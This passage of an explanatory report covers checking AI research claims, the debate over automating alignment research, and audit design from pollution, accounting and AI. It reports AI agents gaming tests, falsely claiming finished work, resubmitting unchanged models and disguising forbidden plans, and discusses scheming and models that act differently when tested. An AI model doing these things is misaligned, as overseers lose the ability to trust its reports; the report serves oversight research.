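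The mistake is easy to catch by testing the definition on a known case. The divisors of 6 add up to 12, so 6 isn't perfect under the agent's definition, which anyone who knows the subject will recognize as wrong. Someone other than the agent should write the test cases, because the agent might choose ones that its definition passes.

Real mistakes can be subtler. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a known result about Fresnel integrals, which appear in optics. It passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into ordinary mathematics, but a later review found that its conditions contradicted each other, so the theorem applied to nothing. The project now tests for this by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and seeing whether the proof still works. If it does, the conditions are probably contradictory. That test would not catch the perfect-number mistake,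 because there are plenty of odd numbers above 1.

*Lean-GAP* (2026) lists eleven suspicious patterns, including definitions that make the central concept true of everything. The patterns differed by model. DeepSeek-R1 tended to state theorems that concluded "true", while GPT-5 more often claimed that an object exists without requiring anything of it. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found hundreds of such faults in the problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving models, including missing assumptions and conditions that nothing can meet.

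### Comparing the formal statement with the paper

Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim, but this is much less work than checking the proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a roughly 26,000-line Lean version of one paper. Its software puts each assumption of a theorem next to the matching phrase in the paper, so the author can confirm them one at a time without reading the proofs. It also marks assumptions the paper never states. In another paper by the same team, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that nobody could repair. Neither was a main result, but the authors had written both up as true.

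A language model can help with the comparison if it doesn't also decide whether the proof is complete. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a system in which an ordinary program checks whether each result has a complete proof, and a model judges only whether the statement matches the paper. The model can be wrong about the match, but it can't make an unproved result count as proved.

A simple "verified" label doesn't show what a proof assumes or whether its formal statement matches the paper. *KAPPA* (2026), which checks proofs in statistics papers, separates results proved outright from those that rely on something the authors cited or assumed, and lists each such assumption with the step that uses it. It has a separate verdict for formal statements that don't match the paper, so a bad translation doesn't count against the authors. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem*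 (2026) names kinds of mismatch that reviewers can look for first, such as extra assumptions, weaker conclusions, and "for every" in place of "there is".

As with other kinds of review, an organisation should have experts recheck a random sample of these comparisons and plant some false ones. Until it knows how often the comparisons are wrong, it can't tell how reliable the claim is, even if it knows how reliable the proof is.

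### Claims that no rerun can settle

Repeated trials cannot directly test some of the most important claims about AI. If a developer claims that a new model will not do anything catastrophic after release, nobody can check this by releasing the model several times. Testers can run it in artificial settings, but the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tasks takes about three million tests without a failure. The tests also have to resemble real use, and the model must not behave better because it has recognised a test.

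*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes this as having to show that dangerous behaviour is absent, whereas most AI research shows that an ability is present. Navaie also looked at ten papers on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded the papers, and with a sample of only ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Many experiments in this field could be repeated, so part of the problem is that nobody has done it.

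Even if every experiment replicates, the conclusion drawn from them together may be wrong, and that is a harder problem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents helps produce a safety assessment of the next, which combines many pieces of evidence to judge how likely the new system is to be dangerous. The paper focuses on scheming, in which a system secretly pursues a goal of its own. It argues that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

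Their argument starts by distinguishing tasks with a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem, from tasks that depend on judgement. People make some of these judgements well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but get others systematically wrong. A safety assessment requires at least two judgements that people get systematically wrong: deciding what an experiment on a substitute, such as a weaker model or an honesty test, implies about the real system, and combining many results that may be wrong for the same reason.

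### Ten reassuring papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the assessor starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper's reassuring result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers were independent, the odds of scheming would fall to 1 to $2^{10}$, or a probability of about 0.1%.

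Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming model would produce the same ten reassuring results as a safe one. The evidence is then

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{2^{10}} + 0.1 \approx 0.101$$

times as likely from a scheming model as from a safe one. The probability of scheming is $0.101/1.101$, or about 9%, which is more than ninety times the first answer. Each paper may be correct about its own experiment, and all ten may replicate perfectly. Another thousand papers built on the same theory would still leave the probability at about 9%. Shared errors limit a panel of reviewers in the same way.

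Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI agents than with human researchers. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share a model and training data will probably make the same errors, and they may produce so much output that nobody can trace which results depend on which.

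Their evidence for unreliable agents is real but indirect. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These results show a tendency to make work look better than it is, but testers caught these cases, so the results don't measure how often such work gets past a careful reviewer. Nobody has yet compared the undetected errors in alignment research done by agents with those in research done by people.

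The final step in the argument is that there may be no safe way to learn from a mistake. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and the error did little harm before experiments and then relativity forced them to give it up. An overconfident safety assessment, by contrast, could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

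This is persuasive for the worst outcomes but too strong as a general description of AI safety. Systems also fail in smaller ways that people survive and study, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Lessons from these failures help with a later, more capable system only if it fails in similar ways and is no better at hiding its failures.

### A more hopeful view

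A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only have to check whether a number, such as a score for honesty, went up. In ordinary science they judge experiments and predictions, which takes more skill, but biologists and physicists have a good record of judging them well. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people mostly have to think about the argument, and their record is much weaker.

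Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in the first two groups and wants to automate that part first. Agents could then run experiments on evaluation itself. For example, researchers could train a model on problems they can grade, then test it on slightly harder ones they can also grade, to learn how far to trust it on problems they can't grade. Checking the process that produced the work matters more as the work becomes harder to judge.

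He also sets a lower target than many critics assume. The agents need only match the best human researchers, and if people could have solved the problem by themselves, they must be able to recognise good work. But, as Carlsmith points out, people know that a human colleague is probably trying to do good research, and they may not know this about an agent. He also agrees that a flawed safety assessment may leave no second chance.

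Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues would test methods on problems with known answers, such as finished research that the agent has never seen. They disagree about how much of the problem remains after agents have done the measurable work. Carlsmith thinks that work will help a great deal with the rest. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on easier tasks will carry over, because nobody can measure whether it has.

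### What automated alignment researchers have done

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the measurable part directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about half an hour and received a score.

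For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

The researchers combined several benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which made it harder to win by exploiting one test. A geometric mean multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, instead of the 53% that an ordinary average would give.

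On all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on larger models, and models trained with them did better than the untrained model in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations that had not been used to choose the methods. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. These results support Carlsmith's view that agents can make real progress where there are good measurements, and the warning from Bowkis and colleagues that a score can rise without an improvement in what it is meant to measure.

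Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. An agent costs about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, so a long search by agents is cheap even if each idea is worse.

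A monitoring system caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, which is equivalent to reporting the best of forty runs. In others, the agent imitated the benchmarks in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cases the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Planting known cases of cheating among the records would show how many the monitor misses.

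The most ambitious test used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks, because Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit. Outsiders can repeat the main experiments, since the code is public and the models are open-weight, but they can't repeat this one because only Anthropic has the early version of Opus.

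On Anthropic's blog, the same study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate because it limits the claim to well-characterised failures. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues say their own results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. The agents improved scores that people had chosen, and nobody asked them to decide whether a model with good scores was safe to release.

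The results support letting agents work on faults that people can already measure, with unseen tests and a record of every attempt, but they don't justify accepting a safety assessment because it cites many successful experiments. An assessment should list the assumptions that several pieces of evidence share and re-estimate the risk with each assumption removed. In the ten-paper example, the estimated risk would rise from 0.1% to 50% if the shared theory were certainly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can combine evidence that shares assumptions by having them forecast sets of related events. A developer could give the same test to the people who sign its safety assessments.

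## Keeping auditors honest: evidence from other fields

Outsiders usually can't see the records behind a developer's safety assessment. A company's books, trial data and emissions are also mostly out of public view, so accountants, drug regulators and pollution inspectors have relied on audits for decades.

Unlike a peer reviewer, an auditor can examine conduct and private records as well as the finished work. Lenders, regulators or customers then act on the auditor's opinion without seeing the evidence. A dishonest audit is therefore more dangerous than a careless review, because readers can still find a mistake that a journal's referees missed, while investors can't check a company's cash themselves.

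In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems across US industries. In a first-party audit a company checks itself, in a second-party audit a customer checks it, and in a third-party audit a supposedly independent outsider does. They warn that a third-party audit may be no better than a first-party one if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and can ignore the result.

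### The company usually picks and pays its auditor

The audited party normally hires the auditor directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no market for third-party audits that worked differently. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, so even an honest auditor has a reason to look less closely.

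Auditors can have a financial reason to be lenient even when nobody bribes them. In research on car emissions tests that Raji and colleagues cite, owners were less likely to return to a testing station that had failed their car. Stations with more chances to sell the owner other services were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded the emissions limits.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting plants have needed a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the state regulator.

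The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. For the fee they received, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

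Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The other 240 carried on as before. The experiment covered two years of audits, 2009 and 2010, and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
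- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

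To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant $p$

$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{backcheck reading}}{\text{standard deviation of backcheck readings}}$$

and averaged the results. An auditor whose readings matched the backchecks would score zero. One mismatch proves little, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day, but an auditor whose readings are too low at plant after plant has no such excuse. A one-in-five chance of a backcheck is also enough to catch a habit. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants, and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance that the colleges visit at least one is

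$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges put the figure at 59%. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

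The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some remained, since auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the reform changed how existing auditors behaved rather than only attracting honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL, the research network behind the project, does not separate the two in its summary *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which reports a 28% fall in "air and water pollutants".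 The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate audit.

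### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and backchecks, because every plant in the new system got all three. Duflo and colleagues argue that each needs the others. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. With backchecks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment, in turn, does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. This argument is convincing as economics, but the experiment didn't test it.

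The evidence for the individual parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The bonus started for every auditor in the new system at the same time, so something else could have caused the increase. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system when the colleges had recently visited one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of a backcheck matters by itself.

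Governments have since copied parts of the package. Gujarat's revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study, according to 3ie, which had supported the research. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors across the state so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. The national rules that India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued also require random assignment, but they leave audit fees to later guidelines and set no minimum share of audits to recheck. Under these rules, an auditor's duties also include audits that a site's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could damage the auditors' credibility. The experiment is good evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence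 for random assignment alone.

### Company accounts

The American energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion before it collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's largest accounting firms, but it broke up the following year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing more than its audit fee if it upset Enron's managers, and it could end up auditing work it had helped to design as a consultant.

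Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now appoints it. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge must change every five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, can punish them, and gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies.

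Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors whom the board could inspect did better audits than those it could not, who were mostly abroad. The two groups worked under different national laws, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. The effect of changing the audit partner is less certain. One study found few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years under a new partner, presumably because the new partner had not reviewed those accounts before.

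Twenty years of inspection have not made audits reliably good. The board's inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An audit with too little evidence can also still reach the right answer. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the results improved again in 2025. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board's chair wants to revamp the programme. That may soon make the trend harder to follow, because a lower rate under new methods wouldn't necessarily mean better audits.

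### Clinical trials and research data

Referees for a medical journal rarely see a patient's file, but inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can visit the hospital and compare a drug trial's data with the original medical records.

In 2015 the journalist Charles Seife looked for published trials in which these inspectors had found serious problems. He identified 57, and in 22 of them the problems included false information. Only three of the 78 journal articles based on these trials mentioned what the inspectors had found. This shows that an audit can find serious problems without the people who rely on the research learning about them. The figures don't show how common such problems are, because the FDA had blacked out so much in its documents that Seife could not identify many other trials.

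Access to raw data helps auditors a great deal, even without a site visit. The anaesthetist John Carlisle checked 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. Where he had a spreadsheet with each patient's data, he judged that 67 of 153 trials (44%) contained false data. Where he had only the manuscript, he judged that six of 373 (2%) did. The journal had asked for some of the spreadsheets because it was already suspicious, which exaggerates the gap but is unlikely to account for all of it. Many of the faults, such as blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another, were visible only in the spreadsheets. The AI auditor in Queen and colleagues' test also did far better with the full record than with the report alone.

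More checking isn't always worth the money, however. Drug companies often pay people to compare trial data with hospital records entry by entry. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues examined 1,168 trials in 2014 and estimated that these comparisons had changed only about 1% of the data. Checking a random sample, then looking more closely wherever something seems odd, would probably find most of the important errors for much less money.

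### Audits of algorithms required by law

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to score or screen job candidates to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

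Few employers seem to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the legally required notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law, used no such tool or decided that the law didn't apply. An employer with a bad ratio has an obvious reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

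The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Even full compliance might have changed little, since an employer can publish a terrible ratio and keep using the tool.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet their duties, such as assessing the risks their services create. An auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry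 out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The platform must later publish the audit report. Serious breaches of the act can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

Platforms still choose their own auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act, a practice that Raji and colleagues criticised when the act was only a proposal. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, most of them by large accounting firms, and it is too early to say how much they have changed the platforms' behaviour. The first fine under the act, €120 million for the social network X in December 2025, came from a case that the European Commission had opened a year before the first audits. That is a reason to keep public investigators even where private audits are compulsory.

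### False comfort

Some critics think audits can do more harm than good, because a company can satisfy the checklist, advertise the result and carry on as before. This is easier when the audit is narrow. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, claimed complete accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation. Raji and colleagues point out that this did not address the legal objections to how the company had collected images of people's faces.

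Fixed checklists also go out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that an audit standard written for ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been useless by the end of 2023, after several new models and new ways of using them had appeared. They want a permanent board, like those in accounting, to keep revising the standards, and fear that audits will otherwise become "safety washing". A board could also be slow or come under the industry's influence, but a standard is almost sure to fall behind if nobody is responsible for updating it.

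Audits are particularly bad at finding deliberate fraud. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after years of clean audits, when €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold turned out not to exist. In a 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips had exposed 43% of the frauds, while external auditors had exposed 3%. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no serious errors, though many people believe an audit rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors of AI companies should either state that their audits don't cover some kinds of deception or use unusually deep access and testing. Because audits can miss deception, any audit system should probably be accompanied by protection for whistleblowers.

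The critics are right about many existing audits, and Gujarat's old system was a clear case of box-ticking. But it did limited harm because the regulator knew the reports were unreliable and mostly ignored them. A bad audit is much more dangerous when people believe it. The same firms did much better work once their incentives changed, which suggests the fault lay more in how the audits were set up than in auditing itself.

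### Choices for whoever sets up an audit

There is a strong case for letting someone other than the audited party appoint the auditor. Raji and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. The main argument for keeping the same auditor is that it can take months to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. Random assignment also needs a reasonably large pool of competent auditors, and choosing at random between two firms that both depend on the same client achieves little.

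The safest way to pay auditors is from a central fund, with a fee set in advance and high enough to cover the real cost of the work. A levy on the whole industry could supply the money. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, but don't recommend a particular model because so few have been tested. If the audited company has to pay the auditor directly, the rules should at least fix the fee and forbid the auditor from selling the company anything else.

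Somebody also has to check the auditor, ideally by repeating a random sample of the work, as the engineering colleges did. This could be cheap for audits of AI agents, because a second auditor can go through the same logs without visiting anyone, and the organiser can plant faults in some logs to see whether the first auditor reports them. The recheckers can also become too friendly with the auditors, which Duflo and colleagues name as a way their own results might fade over time.

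The auditor should decide what to examine. Raji and colleagues describe factory inspections by the accounting firm PwC that missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. Patients in 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards around the time of inspections, which is a good argument for making some visits unannounced. Announced visits may be better for organisational problems, where the auditor needs managers to be present and prepared. The company can fairly seek to protect its secrets, but it can do so by limiting what the auditor may disclose.

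The published report needs to state the standard, the period and the exact system it covers, and what the auditor asked for but did not get, because a one-word opinion is too easy to advertise. Some details have to stay confidential, but the auditor can confirm that the company removed them for a good reason. The company should not decide whether a bad report comes out. HireVue, which sells hiring software, controlled the publicity for an audit it had commissioned and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read it.

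The consequences of a bad opinion are the hardest part to get right. If there are none, as in New York, a company can accept the embarrassment and change nothing. If the only penalty is closure, the regulator may hesitate to use it, and the company will press the auditor much harder for a good opinion. Penalties that rise with the seriousness of the violation avoid some of this, as long as they also apply to ordinary violations. In Gujarat, penalties effectively applied only to plants at several times the legal limit, so plants just above the limit had little reason to clean up.

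## Auditing the companies that build the most capable AI

Pollution auditors in Gujarat knew which substances to measure and what the legal limits were. Nobody has agreed on limits for most AI risks, and a developer can change its system while auditors are still examining it.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues set out how audits of AI developers could work. Their proposal applies to developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a non-profit that promotes independent audits. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or provide assurance, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, and these organisations could get more work if developers adopted the proposal.

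### What the audit covers

An auditor first sets the scope of the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice.

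They recommend auditing the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one system and still give a false impression of the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the main public product, while staff use an internal model that has wider permissions.
- The auditor tests one configuration, and the company then adds a tool or relaxes a filter.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as an agent that chains many steps together.
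- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model are not. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the company's safeguards.

The last of these is a practical concern, since at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

The audit should also cover how the company makes decisions. The auditor needs to know who can delay a release, how the company responds to incidents, and what pressures the people who wrote its safety documents were under. This helps the auditor decide how far to trust everything else the company provides.

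### Access, tests and interviews

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Auditors also need versions of the model with the safeguards switched off. Otherwise they can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it.

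The auditor should choose the tests and write down in advance what would count as a pass. It can test for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and try to break the safeguards. It can also repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations to see whether the company ran them as described. To confirm that customers are getting the model it examined, the auditor can compare the statistical pattern of that model's outputs with that of the public version.

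The company should not see the test questions or train on them. Auditors can include distinctive text, called canary data, in the tests to help detect later whether a model has learned from them.

Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems before models were released, and that developers then dealt with them. This doesn't show how many problems the testers missed.

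Interviews show how a company makes decisions in practice. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. He exaggerates, because documents can contradict what people say. But an auditor who picks one recent release, reads its approval record and then questions everyone who signed it will probably learn more than one who only reads the company's policy.

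### The opinion and the published report

The company should have a chance to correct factual errors in the report before the auditor finalises it. Brundage and colleagues want the company's objections on record, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it. Similarly, financial auditors may qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when a client withholds evidence.

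The full report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. The company could publish this summary itself if the auditor confirmed it was fair. That check should stop the company from presenting a mixed report as a pass. Each conclusion should state the conditions it depends on, such as the exact model version and safety settings, so readers know when it no longer applies.

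### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary widely in how much they can establish, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell which kind took place. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Deception it could survive | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to one system, with some safeguards off, and a few internal documents | Almost none, because the auditor largely accepts the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
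| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Grey-box access to key systems, internal records, interviews across the company | Cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but not sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Most concealment, but not sabotage of the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
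| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Determined deception by a company with large resources, unless it uses a completely new method | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company had followed its release procedure. The auditor would need AAL-3 or higher to say that the company had not secretly done a large training run.

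Secrecy is hard to detect at the lower levels. Suppose a company has 200 internal systems, one of them dangerous, and an auditor examines 20 chosen at random from the company's list. If the list is complete, the auditor has a 10% chance of picking the dangerous system. If the company leaves that system off, the chance is zero, even if the auditor examines all 199 systems on the list.

AAL-3 auditors would look for omissions by tracking computing power. If the company's chips did a total amount of work $C$, and the auditor can attribute an amount $c_i$ to each known project $i$, then

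$$U = C - \sum_i c_i$$

is the work that nobody has explained. Suppose the chips did 100 units of work and the known projects account for 85. The company then has to explain the other 15, which might be routine experiments or might be a hidden training run. The method fails if the company can falsify $C$, which is why AAL-4 auditors would also check the hardware.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best of current practice, so companies can start immediately. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, where the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly and looks at more than one system. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

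Building up audits in that order is sensible, but neither recommended level would reliably expose a company that lies. A good AAL-2 report is fairly strong evidence that an honest company is careful, but much weaker evidence that the company is honest. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical outsider would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They have AAL-4 in mind for cases such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

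### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the US government announced an accord with six AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, and to give the staff in charge enough power to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to an independent board committee that reviews progress.

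The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

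Companies therefore have to hire an auditor a month before their standards must be in place. An auditor who starts promptly may have little to audit against at first, and the company will write the standards itself.

The accord also does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, and two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from the rules that Desai recommends. But the gap is real, and US law closed a similar one for company accounts after Enron.

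Stan notes that no date has been set for finishing the audits, and Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce the commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". A company could apparently keep its promise with a three-week test at AAL-1, or something less, and still be waiting for the results a year later.

### What state and European laws require

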